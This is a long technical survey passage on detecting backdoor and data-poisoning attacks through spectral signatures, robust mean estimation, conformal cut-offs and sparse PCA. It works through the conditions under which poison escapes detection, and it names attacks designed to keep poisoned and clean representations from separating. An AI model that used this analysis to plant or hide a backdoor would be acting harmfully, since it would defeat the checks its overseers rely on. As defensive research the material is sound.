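In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), a clean reference failed after a change in training. The paper tests models for backdoors by examining their weights, and sets the cut-off at the highest score among held-out clean models. The test gave no false positives until it included two clean models trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate, which scored 1.05 and 1.06 times the cut-off. The paper recommends a normalised version of the score instead. This test uses weights rather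 than representations, but a defender who reuses a cut-off for a class's top eigenvalue after changing the training settings runs the same risk.

### Cut-offs for single examples

Clean examples can also provide a cut-off for individual scores. The idea comes from conformal prediction, which ranks a new score among reference scores instead of modelling their distribution. If 1,000 clean reference examples and a new clean example come from the same source, the new score is equally likely to take any of the 1,001 ranks. A cut-off at the 951st smallest reference score therefore flags at most 5% of new clean examples on average.

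The rate for a particular reference set may be higher than that average. Xian, Wang and colleagues, in *A Unified Detection Framework for Inference-Stage Backdoor Defenses* (2023), correct for this by choosing a cut-off λ such that the share of reference scores at or below it is

1 − α + √(log(2/δ)/(2m)),

where m is the number of reference examples. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of reference set, the false-positive rate is then at most α. For m = 1,000, their default, and α = δ = 5%, the cut-off is at about the 99.3rd percentile, so only about seven of the reference examples score higher. The guarantee becomes expensive at lower rates. At α = 1%, a defender would need more than 18,000 clean examples, unless a cut-off at the highest reference score, with no guarantee, is good enough.

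Xian and colleagues screen the inputs that a trained model receives, which suits the method because neither those inputs nor the reference examples were used in training. Training data are harder to screen, even if the network treats them and the reference examples alike, because the top eigenvector fits the examples used to compute it and gives them larger scores than fresh ones. In a clean class of 5,000 examples with 4,096 dimensions, the squared projections average about 3.6σ², compared with σ² for fresh clean examples. A cut-off that flags 5% of fresh examples would flag about 30% of the class. With 64 dimensions, it would flag about 8%. Including the reference examples when computing the eigenvector makes the comparison fairer.

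Even with a limit on false positives, most flagged examples can be clean. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (2026) tests such cut-offs on attacks that poison CIFAR-10 by changing only the labels. When trucks were labelled as deer, one detector with its cut-off set for a 5% false-positive rate on 1,000 trusted examples flagged 3,661 images and caught 99.3% of the poison. The reported figures imply about 1,500 poisoned images, so nearly 2,200 of the flagged images were clean. Lowering the rate to 2% removed more than half of these false positives and still caught 98.5% of the poison.

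When the poison consisted of dogs labelled as cats, a different detector caught 81.9% of it at the 5% setting but only 38.8% at 2%. The reference examples determine how many clean images a cut-off flags, but the share of poison it catches depends on how far apart the scores of clean and poisoned images are.

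## What other tests can find when the top eigenvalue shows nothing

Below the BBP threshold, the top eigenvalue of a large poisoned class behaves like that of a clean one. But the poison still shifts the other eigenvalues slightly, moves the class mean and skews the data along Δ, and a test could look for any of these changes.

### What contiguity rules out

*Detection limits in the high-dimensional spiked rectangular model* (El Alaoui and Jordan, 2018) defines two hypotheses as contiguous if every event whose probability goes to zero under one as the data grow also has a probability that goes to zero under the other. Suppose this holds for the hypotheses that a class is clean and that it is poisoned. If a test's false-alarm rate goes to zero, its probability of flagging a poisoned class must also go to zero, so it misses almost every attack. Contiguity therefore means that no test can have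 both error rates go to zero, but a test may still do better than guessing.

Onatski, Moreira and Hallin (2013), in *Asymptotic power of sphericity tests for high-dimensional data*, studied n Gaussian observations with variance σ² in every direction except one unknown direction, where the variance is σ²(1 + ℓ). They proved that the eigenvalues under the two hypotheses are contiguous when ℓ < √γ and stop being contiguous when ℓ > √γ. Below the threshold, the best test based on the eigenvalues detects the spike with limiting probability

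1 − Φ(z − √(−½ ln(1 − ℓ²/γ))),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function and z is 1.645 for a 5% false-alarm rate. The result carries over to a poisoned class with Gaussian noise, because the limiting behaviour of the eigenvalues then depends only on ℓ and γ.

The class discussed earlier has 5,000 examples in 4,096 dimensions, with 1% poisoned and the clean and poisoned means 9σ apart. The two groups hardly overlap, but ℓ is 0.80, below the threshold of 0.905. The formula gives a detection rate of 22%. A test based on the top eigenvalue has a limiting detection rate of 5%, the same as its false-alarm rate.

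### Where the extra information is

The best test combines all the eigenvalues. Its statistic depends on the sum of ln(z₀ − λᵢ), where λᵢ are the eigenvalues in units of σ² and z₀ = (1 + ℓ)(1 + γ/ℓ). The outlier appears at z₀ when the spike is above the threshold. Below the threshold, no eigenvalue reaches z₀, but the poison makes small changes throughout the spectrum that the sum can detect.

The defender doesn't know ℓ in advance. Onatski and colleagues found that a likelihood-ratio test, computed with the best-fitting value of ℓ, comes close to the optimal detection rate. Their paper *Signal Detection in High Dimension* (2012) reports the same result for several spikes, which an attacker with several triggers would produce. It also reports that older tests fall far short of the optimum.

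These tests need very accurate noise assumptions. In the 9σ example, the eigenvalues of a clean class add up to about 4,096σ², with a standard deviation of 1.28σ², and the poison adds 0.80σ². An error of 0.03% in σ² would change the expected total by more than the poison does. If the defender doesn't know σ² and uses only the eigenvalues' relative sizes, the best detection rate drops from 22% to 15%. A simpler test, which measures how far the eigenvalues spread around their average, has a detection rate of 11%. Below the threshold, that test's rate never exceeds 13% in the limit.

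Since real activations fit the noise model poorly, tests for changes this small would reject nearly every clean class. Finotello and colleagues propose a method that follows the shape of the whole spectrum and report a detection limit below the BBP threshold. They designed it for signals spread over many directions, so their result doesn't show that a defender could detect a single trigger.

### Why a small poisoned group is a special case

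The eigenvalues don't show which examples produced the variance. This would lose little information if the examples' positions along the spike were Gaussian, but in a poisoned class they cluster around two values, with far more examples near one than the other. A test could therefore look for a small set of examples that are all shifted in the same direction.

Mathematicians understand this best for a symmetric matrix. Give each of n examples a label Xᵢ, equal to √((1 − ε)/ε) for a share ε of them and −√(ε/(1 − ε)) for the rest, so that the labels have mean zero and variance 1. For every pair of examples, the observer sees

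Yᵢⱼ = √(λ/n) XᵢXⱼ + noise of variance 1,

where λ is the signal strength. (A poisoned class gives a loosely similar table if one takes the inner product of every pair of representations.) PCA recovers information about the labels only when λ > 1, whatever ε is.

Lelarge and Miolane (2016), in *Fundamental limits of symmetric low-rank matrix estimation*, proved a formula for the smallest error any estimator can achieve with unlimited computing time. If the smaller group makes up at least ½ − 1/(2√3) of the examples, or about 21%, no estimator can beat guessing until λ reaches 1. If the group is smaller than that, the best estimator starts to beat guessing at some λ below 1, where PCA still cannot.

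The figure of 21% comes from the skewness of the labels. The formula finds the overlap q between the best estimate and the true labels by maximising a function of q. For small q, this function is approximately

λ(λ − 1)q²/4 + λ³(s² − 2)q³/12,

where s² = 1/(ε(1 − ε)) − 4 is the squared skewness of the labels. When λ is slightly below 1, the first term is negative but very small. If s² exceeds 2, the second term is positive and outweighs it at some small positive q, so the estimate carries information. The condition s² > 2 is the same as ε(1 − ε) < 1/6, or ε < 0.211.

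El Alaoui, Krzakala and Jordan (2018), in *Fundamental limits of detection in the spiked Wigner model*, proved that detection has the same threshold as estimation in this symmetric model. Above the threshold, a likelihood-ratio test distinguishes signal from noise with certainty in the limit, even where the top eigenvalue does not reveal the signal. Below it, the two hypotheses are contiguous, and the best test's limiting error depends on λ but not on the distribution of the labels, so lopsided labels help only by lowering the threshold. With two equal groups and λ = 0.9, the best test's false-alarm and miss rates add up to 68%, compared with 100% for guessing.

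### What carries over to a poisoned class

The representations in a class form a rectangular matrix, with one factor for the labels and another for the direction Δ. *Fundamental limits of low-rank matrix estimation* (Miolane, 2017) proves the corresponding formula for the best estimation error. In its numerical example, both factors take two values in unequal proportions, and the threshold is again strictly below PCA's.

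In a poisoned class, only the labels need be lopsided, since Δ could point anywhere. The theorem covers this case if the entries of Δ are modelled as Gaussian. Expanding the formula as before shows that the best estimator beats PCA whenever

ε(1 − ε) < 1/(6 + 2/√γ).

As γ grows, the limit on ε approaches 21%, as in the symmetric model. With 5,000 examples, the limit is about 14% in 4,096 dimensions and 4.4% in 64 dimensions. Most of the attacks described earlier poisoned 1 to 10% of a class, so PCA on the full representation isn't the best possible method against them.

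An exhaustive search shows how large the advantage can be. Suppose the defender tries every way of picking 50 examples out of 5,000. Each choice's score is the squared distance between the mean of those 50 and the mean of the rest, multiplied by 50 × 4,950/5,000 and divided by σ². In pure noise, this score averages 4,096, with a standard deviation of about 90. There are about 10¹²⁰ choices, so some will score much higher by chance, but a bound on the tail of the chi-squared distribution shows that the highest score is unlikely to exceed about 6,600. If the means of the poisoned and clean examples are 9σ apart, the poisoned set scores about 8,100.

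The search would therefore almost always detect the poison that the eigenvalue tests usually miss. It would succeed at any distance somewhat above 7σ, whereas the BBP threshold is 9.6σ. With 250 poisoned examples, a 5% share, the same argument requires a distance of 4.8σ, which is above the BBP threshold of 4.4σ, so any advantage there is probably small.

No computer could try 10¹²⁰ choices, and Lelarge and Miolane conjecture that no efficient algorithm beats guessing in the symmetric model below λ = 1. Their argument uses the kind of algorithm that Montanari and Venkataramanan used to refine the top eigenvector. Each round multiplies a very small overlap by about λ, so an estimate that starts with almost no information loses it when λ < 1. Miolane notes a similar conjecture for rectangular data. Nobody has proved either conjecture, so an efficient method could still exist. In principle,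 a defender who had already identified some poisoned examples could start the refinement from a larger overlap, where this argument doesn't apply.

The theory of detection is less complete for rectangular data than for symmetric data. El Alaoui and Jordan show that, when the entries of both factors are bounded, a test can detect the spike with certainty wherever the error formula allows estimation. They prove contiguity only for weak spikes. For a poisoned class, their proof requires ℓ to be below about ε√γ, which is 1% of the BBP threshold when 1% of the examples are poisoned. They conjecture that contiguity holds up to the estimation limit.

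In the region their proof covers, the best test on the full data has the same limiting power as the eigenvalue test of Onatski and colleagues with known σ², so no other test can detect very weak poison with more power in the limit.

### Testing the class mean

A defender who knows the clean mean can look for the shift εΔ that the poison causes in the class mean. Detectors based on the covariance remove this shift when they subtract the class average.

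Suppose the defender measures the squared distance from the class mean x̄ to the known clean mean. If the class is clean, n‖x̄ − μ_clean‖²/σ² averages p, with a standard deviation of √(2p). The poison adds nε²‖Δ‖²/σ². To stand out, the addition must be comparable to the standard deviation, so the test needs

ε²‖Δ‖²/σ² of order √p/n.

The top eigenvalue reveals the poisoned examples only when ε‖Δ‖²/σ² exceeds about √(p/n). Ignoring constant factors, the mean test can detect a smaller gap than the top eigenvalue can once the number of poisoned examples, εn, exceeds about √n, or 71 for a class of 5,000. If both tests have a 5% false-alarm rate and a 50% chance of detection, the crossover is at about 140 poisoned examples. It hardly depends on the dimension p, because both tests' requirements on ‖Δ‖² grow as √p.

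In practice, a defender estimates the clean mean from m verified examples, and that estimate has its own random error. This raises the noise variance in each direction from σ²/n to σ²(1/n + 1/m), so the groups must be √(1 + n/m) times as far apart to be detected. The table gives the distance at which each test has a 50% chance of detection, for 5,000 examples in 4,096 dimensions and a 5% false-alarm rate.

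| Poisoned examples | Top eigenvalue | Clean mean known | 5,000 clean examples | 1,000 clean examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10.0σ | 17.4σ | 24.6σ | 42.5σ |
| 250 | 4.6σ | 3.5σ | 4.9σ | 8.5σ |
| 500 | 3.3σ | 1.7σ | 2.5σ | 4.3σ |

With m = 1,000 clean examples, the mean test is worse than the top eigenvalue in every row. The rough crossover rises from 71 poisoned examples to √n(1 + n/m), or 424, and the constant factor about doubles that. Collecting more suspicious examples doesn't fix this, because the error from the clean examples remains.

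The test is also sensitive to any other difference between the two sets. With 250 poisoned examples and means 3.5σ apart, the poison moves the class mean by only 0.17σ. Photographs from a different source could easily differ by that much. Training pulls scores towards their labels, so training only on the suspicious class could also move its mean. The verified examples should therefore again be in the training set.

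The mean test is better than the top eigenvector for detecting an attack, but worse for identifying the poisoned examples. The difference x̄ − μ_clean estimates εΔ, so the defender could rank the examples by their projection on it. But at 3.5σ, the estimate's overlap with Δ is only about 0.04, and the projected clean and poisoned groups lie less than 0.7 standard deviations apart. At 6σ they are 1.9 standard deviations apart, compared with 4.2 for projections on the top eigenvector.

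### Testing for skewness

Skewness doesn't require a clean mean. If clean examples are symmetric around their mean, their third central moment is zero in every direction, however large the variance. A poisoned group with the same symmetric noise contributes

ε(1 − ε)(1 − 2ε)‖Δ‖³

along Δ. This can reveal poison hidden by larger clean variances. In the 64-dimensional example where the poison's eigenvalue ranked 33rd, behind 32 directions of natural variation, the examples' projections on the 33rd eigenvector have a skewness of about 2, while the standard error is only 0.035. Even after correcting for 64 directions, a cut-off of about 0.12 would be enough.

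Checking the eigenvectors takes little computation, but it is still limited by the BBP threshold. Below the threshold, no eigenvector overlaps substantially with Δ when the clean variances are equal, so the data have little skewness along any of them. The defender would have to search all directions for the one with the greatest skewness.

Searching all directions for skewness raises the noise level by a factor of order √p. With 64 dimensions and 5,000 examples, the noise rises from 0.035 to roughly 0.3, in units of σ³. A 5% poisoned group contributes 0.34 when its mean is 2σ from the clean mean and 1.15 when it is 3σ away, so the search might find the group at 3σ but probably not the one at 2σ. The top eigenvalue can already detect the group at 2σ when clean variances are equal, so skewness offers no advantage there.

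In high dimensions the search also fails because a single clean example can add more to the third moment than the poisoned examples do. A direction that points straight at one clean example gives that example a projection of about √p, which alone adds p^(3/2)/n. In 4,096 dimensions with 5,000 examples, this is about 52, whereas 50 poisoned examples at a distance of 9σ add only 7. The search would therefore return the direction of an arbitrary clean image. Reducing a single example's contribution to 1 would take about 262,000 examples. The computation is also much harder than PCA, because no general method finds the direction of greatest skewness as efficiently as an eigenvector calculation finds the direction of greatest variance.

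Real activations are often skewed without any poison. Many networks use units that output zero for every negative input, so a feature found in only a few photographs produces many values near zero and a long tail of positive ones. Small harmless groups within a class would cause false alarms here too.

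## Guarantees against an adversary who may place the poison anywhere

The BBP threshold and the overlap formulas assume that the poisoned examples are distributed much like the clean ones, but with a shifted mean. An attacker doesn't have to satisfy this assumption. Researchers in robust statistics therefore look for guarantees that hold when a fraction ε of the data is arbitrary. These guarantees require assumptions about the clean data instead.

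### Huber contamination and strong contamination

In Huber's contamination model, which dates from the 1960s, the data come from a mixture (1 − ε)X + εN, where X is the clean distribution and N is any distribution the adversary chooses, such as the shifted cloud. The adversary can only add examples and has to choose N without seeing the clean sample.

*Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019) uses a harsher model called strong contamination. The adversary inspects all n clean examples and replaces up to εn of them with arbitrary points.

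An adversary who can remove clean examples can shift the mean further without raising the variance. Suppose clean data are Gaussian with variance 1 along some direction and ε is 5%. Deleting the most extreme 5% of examples along that direction leaves the rest with variance 0.76. Replacing them with points 2.4 standard deviations to one side brings the variance back to about 1 and moves the mean by 0.12. Under Huber contamination, the same points would have raised the variance.

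Seeing the sample first can also help the adversary. *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* (2023) proves that tests of whether a mean has moved can need more data against an adversary who adapts to the sample than against one who doesn't. It also gives strong evidence that this difference disappears when the defender is limited to efficient algorithms.

An attacker who adds marked planes to the bird class comes close to Huber's model. An attacker who alters photographs already in the class also removes clean examples, so strong contamination describes that attack better. Real attackers are weaker than either model assumes, because they choose images and control the representations only indirectly. But the poison also changes the network that computes the representations, which shifts the clean representations too, and neither model allows for that. A guarantee about representations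 therefore has to assume that the clean ones remain well behaved in a poisoned network.

Any such guarantee requires some assumption about the clean data. Diakonikolas and Kane give the example of a distribution that puts probability exactly ε on its mean and spreads the rest so thinly that no other value ever repeats. Without contamination, a statistician can find the mean by waiting for a repeated value. An adversary who moves those examples elsewhere erases all information about the mean.

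### Why the goal is the mean

Diakonikolas and Kane note that it may be impossible to tell some corrupted examples from clean ones. A Gaussian example in p dimensions typically lies about √p standard deviations from the mean, or 64 when p = 4,096. Corrupted points placed at that distance in random directions look just like clean ones, but their effects on the mean nearly cancel because they lie in different directions.

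If the same points all lie in one direction, they move the mean by ε√p standard deviations, or 3.2σ when ε is 5%. Their lengths are still normal, so deleting unusually long vectors doesn't help. Taking the median of each coordinate can also leave an error of order ε√p. A defender has to deal with these outliers, which increase the variance along their shared direction.

### The filter, step by step

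Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues turned this observation into an algorithm in *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (2016). Earlier efficient methods tolerated only a corrupted fraction that shrank as the dimension grew. The algorithm, a filter, tolerates a constant fraction, and its error doesn't depend on the dimension. For Gaussian data with variance 1 in every direction, the filter works as follows.

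1. Discard any example whose distance from the others is far greater than √p.
2. Compute the mean and covariance of the remaining examples. Find the eigenvalue that differs most from 1 and its eigenvector v.
3. If the difference is at most a constant times ε log(1/ε), stop and return the mean.
4. Otherwise, project the examples on v. Find a T such that the share of examples more than T + δ from the mean exceeds 8exp(−T²/2) plus a small correction. Delete those examples and go back to step 2.

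The margin δ is 3√(ε × the difference found in step 2) and allows for error in the current mean. At most a share 2exp(−T²/2) of Gaussian data lies more than T from its mean, so if the share of examples beyond the cutoff exceeds 8exp(−T²/2), most of those examples must be corrupted. Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that a suitable T exists whenever the filter reaches step 4. Each round may delete clean examples, but it deletes more corrupted ones, and the filter runs for at most order p rounds, up to logarithmic factors.

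Suppose a class has 5,000 examples in 64 dimensions, 250 of them poisoned, and the clean and poisoned means are 6σ apart. The top eigenvalue is about 2.73, so δ is 0.88. At T = 3.5, the filter deletes the examples beyond the cut-off if they make up just over 2% of the class or more. About 4.5% of the class lies beyond it, so the filter deletes about 225 poisoned examples and probably no clean ones.

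The 25 that remain add only about 0.09 to the variance, which is below the BBP threshold of 0.116. The top eigenvalue drops back to the edge of the bulk, and the remaining poison shifts the mean by about 0.02σ. (Noise alone puts the top eigenvalue 0.24 above 1 in a class of this size. The stopping level is 0.15 times an unspecified constant, so the filter could stop here only if the constant were at least 1.6.)

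Tran and colleagues' detector makes a single pass and deletes a fixed quota from every class. The filter recomputes the eigenvector after each deletion and deletes nothing from a class whose eigenvalues look normal, but the defender needs to know the clean covariance. Without that knowledge, step 3 would flag clean photographs, as the Tracy–Widom test does.

The exponential cut-off also depends on Gaussian tails. If the defender knows only that the clean variance is bounded in every direction, Diakonikolas and Kane delete examples at random instead. They score each of the εn examples furthest out along v by its squared projection, give all others zero, and delete each example with probability proportional to its score. When the variance is too large, corrupted examples have at least half of the total score, so on average they make up at least half of the deletions. Tran and colleagues use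 the same squared projection as their outlier score.

The original analysis required far more data than most applications have. *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (2017) reduced the amount needed and ran the algorithms in hundreds of dimensions. One test used genetic records whose principal components reproduce the map of Europe. Added noise hid the map, and the robust method recovered it.

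### A small top eigenvalue certifies the mean

The stopping rule is safe because of a lemma that uses the mixture identity. Suppose the top eigenvalue of a contaminated class is 1 + λ. Split the class into its clean and corrupted examples, and let Δ be the difference between their means. The variance along Δ can't exceed the top eigenvalue, so

1 + λ ≥ (1 − ε)(clean variance along Δ) + ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖².

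The inequality leaves out the corrupted examples' own spread because including it could only make the right side larger, so the inequality holds whatever shape the poison has.

Next, the clean examples need to have nearly normal variance along Δ, even if the adversary has removed some of them. Diakonikolas and Kane call a clean sample (ε, δ)-stable if, after the removal of any fraction ε of it, the mean in every direction stays within δ of the truth and the variance within δ²/ε of 1. (This δ is different from the filter's margin.) For a stable sample, the inequality limits ‖Δ‖ to the order of δ/ε + √(λ/ε). The corrupted examples displace the class mean by ε‖Δ‖, and the missing clean ones displace it by at most about δ. The total error is therefore at most of order

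δ + √(ελ).

To move the mean by a distance s, an adversary who controls a fraction ε of the data must place those points s/ε away on average, which adds at least s²/ε to the variance however the points are arranged.

A small top eigenvalue certifies that the mean is nearly right, but the mean can also be nearly right when the top eigenvalue is large. For example, corrupted points placed symmetrically on both sides of the clean mean raise the variance without moving the mean.

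### Error rates and sample sizes

The size of δ depends on the tails of the clean data. Removing the top 5% of a Gaussian sample along one direction moves its mean by about 0.11 standard deviations, and with heavier tails the same removal can move it further. The table gives the resulting errors and the sample sizes the guarantees require, up to constants and logarithmic factors.

| Assumption about clean data | Error in the mean | Error at ε = 5% | Examples needed | p = 64, ε = 5% | p = 4,096, ε = 5% |
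|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance at most σ² in every direction | σ√ε | 0.22σ | p/ε | 1,280 | 82,000 |
| Variance σ² in every direction, Gaussian-like tails | σε√log(1/ε) | 0.09σ | p/ε² | 25,600 | 1.6 million |

Up to constants, no method can achieve smaller errors under these assumptions. If the clean data have variance at most σ², a fraction ε of them could naturally lie σ/√ε from the rest, since that adds only about σ² to the variance. This group would shift the mean by σ√ε. An adversary could plant an identical group, and there would be no way to tell from the data whether to include it when estimating the mean.

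This also explains the condition in Tran and colleagues' lemma, ‖Δ‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε. At distances below about σ/√ε, a poisoned group could look like a natural part of any class that meets the lemma's variance bound. A defender who assumes only that bound can't replace 1/ε with anything much smaller. The robust whitening theorem reduces this factor to log(1/ε), but only for Gaussian data.

If the clean data are exactly Gaussian, the theoretical limit falls to order εσ. Diakonikolas and Kane describe a more elaborate filter that reaches this limit under Huber contamination. Under strong contamination, there is evidence that no efficient algorithm can improve on ε√log(1/ε).

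All of this assumes that the clean covariance is known or bounded. To estimate an unknown covariance, Diakonikolas and colleagues pair up the examples and subtract one example in each pair from the other, which cancels the mean and at most doubles the share of corrupted data. The covariance is then the average of the matrices xxᵀ, so estimating it is another robust mean problem, now with about p² coordinates. The number of examples needed therefore grows as p², so SPECTRE has to reduce the dimension first. *Outlier-Robust High-Dimensional Sparse Estimation via Iterative Filtering* (2019) shows that the filter can take advantage of a mean with only a few nonzero coordinates.

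### How the two theories fit together

The spiked model and the certificate agree about how far hidden poison can move the mean. Poison stays below the BBP threshold when ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖² ≤ σ²√γ. It moves the class mean by ε‖Δ‖, so for small ε an undetected group moves it by at most about

σ√(ε√γ).

This is the certificate's bound √(ελ) with λ = √γ. If n = p/ε², then √γ = ε and the bound becomes εσ, the smallest error that any method can guarantee for Gaussian data. The robust theory's sample size is therefore the point at which poison that can't be detected from the top eigenvalue shifts the mean by no more than this unavoidable error.

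With 5,000 examples, 5% of them poisoned, the bound is 0.08σ in 64 dimensions and 0.21σ in 4,096. Even without poison, the average of 5,000 examples differs from the true mean by about σ√γ, which is 0.11σ in 64 dimensions and 0.90σ in 4,096. So undetected poison shifts the mean less than ordinary sampling error does whenever ε is below about √γ.

But a backdoor doesn't need to move the mean. In the earlier class with 4,096 dimensions, the top eigenvalue doesn't reveal 50 poisoned examples 9σ from the clean mean. They move the mean by only 0.09σ, which someone estimating the average representation could ignore. But a later layer could easily use the 9σ separation to produce the attacker's label. The 25 examples the filter left behind might matter too, since Hayase and colleagues' periodic attack sometimes worked with 31.

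More data narrows this gap between the two goals. At n = p/ε², a group below the threshold lies at most about 1σ from the clean mean, so the trigger causes hardly any shift in the layer being examined, though it might still cause a noticeable one in another layer.

The same difficulty arises when a defender uses robust estimates during training. Each training step follows an average of gradients, one per example, and a robust mean keeps that average close to its clean value. Diakonikolas and Kane explain how this leads to a model that performs nearly as well as possible on clean data. The guarantee doesn't exclude a backdoor, because attackers also aim for high accuracy on clean data and a backdoored network already achieves it. Tran and colleagues tried such methods on their attacks and found that the methods couldn't reliably detect the poisoned images.

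### Data on which the shifted-cloud prediction fails

If the poisoned representations are spread over many directions with no common displacement, Δ is small and the extra variance is divided among many eigenvalues. In the extreme case, they look like ordinary noise. A single trigger probably makes this less likely, because training rewards the network for responding to it consistently. But the marked trucks on which SPECTRE's top eigenvector did badly varied widely in many directions, so real attacks can produce some of this spread.

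**Poison along directions of large natural variance.** The bound σ² must cover the direction in which clean examples vary most, and a large σ² weakens every guarantee. For the clean birds in Tran and colleagues' data, σ² is at least 285. With one eleventh of the class poisoned, the guaranteed error σ√ε is about 5.1, before any constant factor. The 500 marked planes moved the class mean by 6.2. For the cats, the guaranteed error is about 4.3 and the mean moved by 7.3. Both attacks succeeded about 90% of the time or more while moving the mean by less than twice the guaranteed error.

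When the poison does not shift the mean (Δ = 0), the spike strength ℓ is also zero. The top eigenvalue can still rise if the poisoned examples vary more than the clean ones in some direction, because the term εΣ_poison remains in the mixture identity. If the poisoned and clean examples also have the same covariance, no method based only on means and covariances can find the poison. Granziol's near-clones at the last layer suggest that training moves representations some way towards this case.

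### Backdoors and natural features

Even a detector that handled all these cases would still have to distinguish poison from an unusual but clean part of the data. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) that this is impossible without assumptions.

One of their examples uses ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They pasted computer-generated hats onto pictures of cats and left the labels unchanged. A network trained on the result tended to classify other things wearing hats as cats. The images were plausible and correctly labelled, and an honest collection could have contained many cats in hats by chance. The same dataset could therefore come from an attacker or from honest collection. Any detector must give the same result in both cases, so it will be wrong in one of them.

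In another example, nobody has tampered with the training data. Adding a small tennis ball to a photograph can make an ordinary ImageNet classifier label the photograph "tennis ball", so the ball works as a trigger. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports that most kinds of injected backdoor have natural counterparts in models trained on clean data.

A birds-over-water subgroup flagged by a spectral test is a mild case of the same problem, and so is the C function strcpy in a model that looks for security flaws in code. *Securing Code Understanding* (2026) notes that strcpy is a legitimate clue because it is directly associated with unsafe memory operations. The paper therefore looks for features that a model relies on far more than their meaning justifies, and concedes that the boundary isn't always clear.

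In *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) prove that no detector can work against every adversary without some knowledge of what the adversary does, unless the data can take only a very small number of values. They stress that this doesn't rule out detection in specific settings.

Robust statistics avoids the problem by assuming something about the clean distribution, such as Gaussian tails. Khaddaj and colleagues object that almost no such properties are known for photographs. They propose an assumption about the attack instead, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset.

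Strength is defined using many networks trained on random subsets of the data. Take the examples that have a certain feature, such as a hat, and let g(k) be the average output on them when exactly k training examples have the feature, where the output measures the network's confidence in an example's stated label. The feature's strength at k is g(k + 1) − g(k), the effect of adding one more such example. The assumption is that, when a fixed share of the examples with each feature is in the training set, the trigger is stronger than every other feature that appears in equally many examples. If some natural feature were stronger, it would make a better backdoor than the attacker's trigger, and a defender would have no reason to flag the trigger first.

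The method estimates how much each training example affects the network's output on every other example, then searches for a group whose members strongly support one another. Khaddaj and colleagues prove that the best such group is exactly the set of marked examples if the assumption holds by a wide enough margin and the estimates are accurate. Finding the best group exactly is intractable in general, so they use a local search and delete the examples it selects most often.

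The assumption appeared to hold in seven of the eight attacks tested on CIFAR-10. In the eighth, which poisoned 5% of the data, half of the poison was already enough to install the backdoor fully, so one more marked image changed nothing and the measured strength was about zero. Training on 30% of the data instead of 50% restored the signal. An effective trigger has to be strong at some number of examples, but the defender doesn't know that number in advance.

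In one attack with false labels and 1.5% of the training data poisoned, a network trained without any defence classified 19.9% of marked test images correctly. Accuracy on these images was 31.0% with Tran and colleagues' detector, 20.2% with SPECTRE and 85.1% with the new method. Tran and colleagues' detector did slightly better than the new method on two clean-label attacks, scoring 85.4% against 83.7% on one and 85.6% against 84.8% on the other. The new method also needs a great deal of computation, since each experiment involved training 100,000 networks.

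### What each camp claims

Spiked-model theorems give exact values for the threshold and the eigenvector's accuracy, but they describe signals in noise and don't cover an adversary. Diakonikolas and Kane claim protection against an adversary, but only for the estimate. They say a defender doesn't need to find every outlier, and their results don't specify the constants.

Tran and colleagues used the robust theory to identify individual poisoned examples, a task it wasn't designed for. In 2018 they described spectral signatures as a property of all known backdoor attacks and as "a certain barrier in the design of backdoor attacks". They wrote that an attacker would have to rule out such signatures or argue that training never creates them. That claim now looks too strong, because their detector missed most of the poison in several of Hayase and colleagues' attacks, and Khaddaj and colleagues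 cite other attacks designed to keep poisoned and clean representations from separating.

In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) try to remove backdoors without detecting them. They compare this to washing one's hands, which removes germs without first finding them. They start from an earlier proof that whoever trains a model can sometimes plant a backdoor that nobody can detect without breaking standard cryptography.

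The idea comes from a method for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds correctly for most inputs but not all. To compute x + y, a user can pick a random u, use the program to compute x + u and y − u, and then use it to add the two results. Repeating this with new values of u and taking the most common result makes an error very unlikely, even though the user never learns which inputs the program gets wrong. Goldwasser and colleagues apply a similar method to a suspect model. They replace the input that an attacker may have chosen with random ones that look like ordinary data, and combine the model's outputs.

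The proofs by Goldwasser and colleagues assume only what the user can check directly about the suspect model, such as its accuracy. But they require the true labels to follow a simple rule, for example to be close to a linear or polynomial function of the input. Nobody has shown that the labels of photographs follow such a rule, and the researchers call their results preliminary evidence that the approach could work on real models.

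## Triggers confined to few coordinates and the limits of computation

Plain PCA searches every direction in the representation, and the more directions it searches, the more likely noise alone is to produce a large variance in one of them. If a trigger changes only a few coordinates, a defender could detect a much weaker spike by searching only the directions that involve few coordinates. An exhaustive search of those directions would take far too long. Faster methods can detect some of these weaker spikes, but there is strong evidence, though no proof, that no fast method can detect all the spikes that the exhaustive search would.

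### Sparse PCA and its three thresholds

A vector is k-sparse if at most k of its entries are nonzero. In this section, k counts coordinates, not poisoned examples. Sparse PCA looks for a k-sparse direction along which the data vary unusually. *Optimal detection of sparse principal components in high dimension* (Berthet and Rigollet, 2012) treats detection as a choice between two hypotheses. Under the first, the n examples are Gaussian noise with variance 1 in all p dimensions. Under the second, the variance is 1 + ℓ along one unknown k-sparse direction. A poisoned class fits the second hypothesis only roughly, as with the other spiked models, but ℓ has the same meaning as in those models.

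The strength needed for detection depends on how the defender searches. The table drops constant factors.

| Method | Spike strength needed | p = n = 10,000, k = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive search over sets of k coordinates | √(k log p/n) | 0.14 |
| Known fast methods | k√(log p/n) | 0.61 |
| Plain PCA | √(p/n) | 1 |

The exhaustive search computes the top eigenvalue of the sample covariance restricted to each set of k coordinates and keeps the largest. Berthet and Rigollet prove that no test of any kind can detect a spike much weaker than this search can, provided p is well above k². But with p = 10,000 coordinates and k = 20, there are about 4 × 10⁶¹ sets to check, so nobody could run the search.

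A method counts as fast if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the data. The known fast methods need a spike √k times as strong as exhaustive search does, a factor of about 4.5 here. In both cases the required strength shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of examples, so a defender could make up the difference by collecting k times as many.

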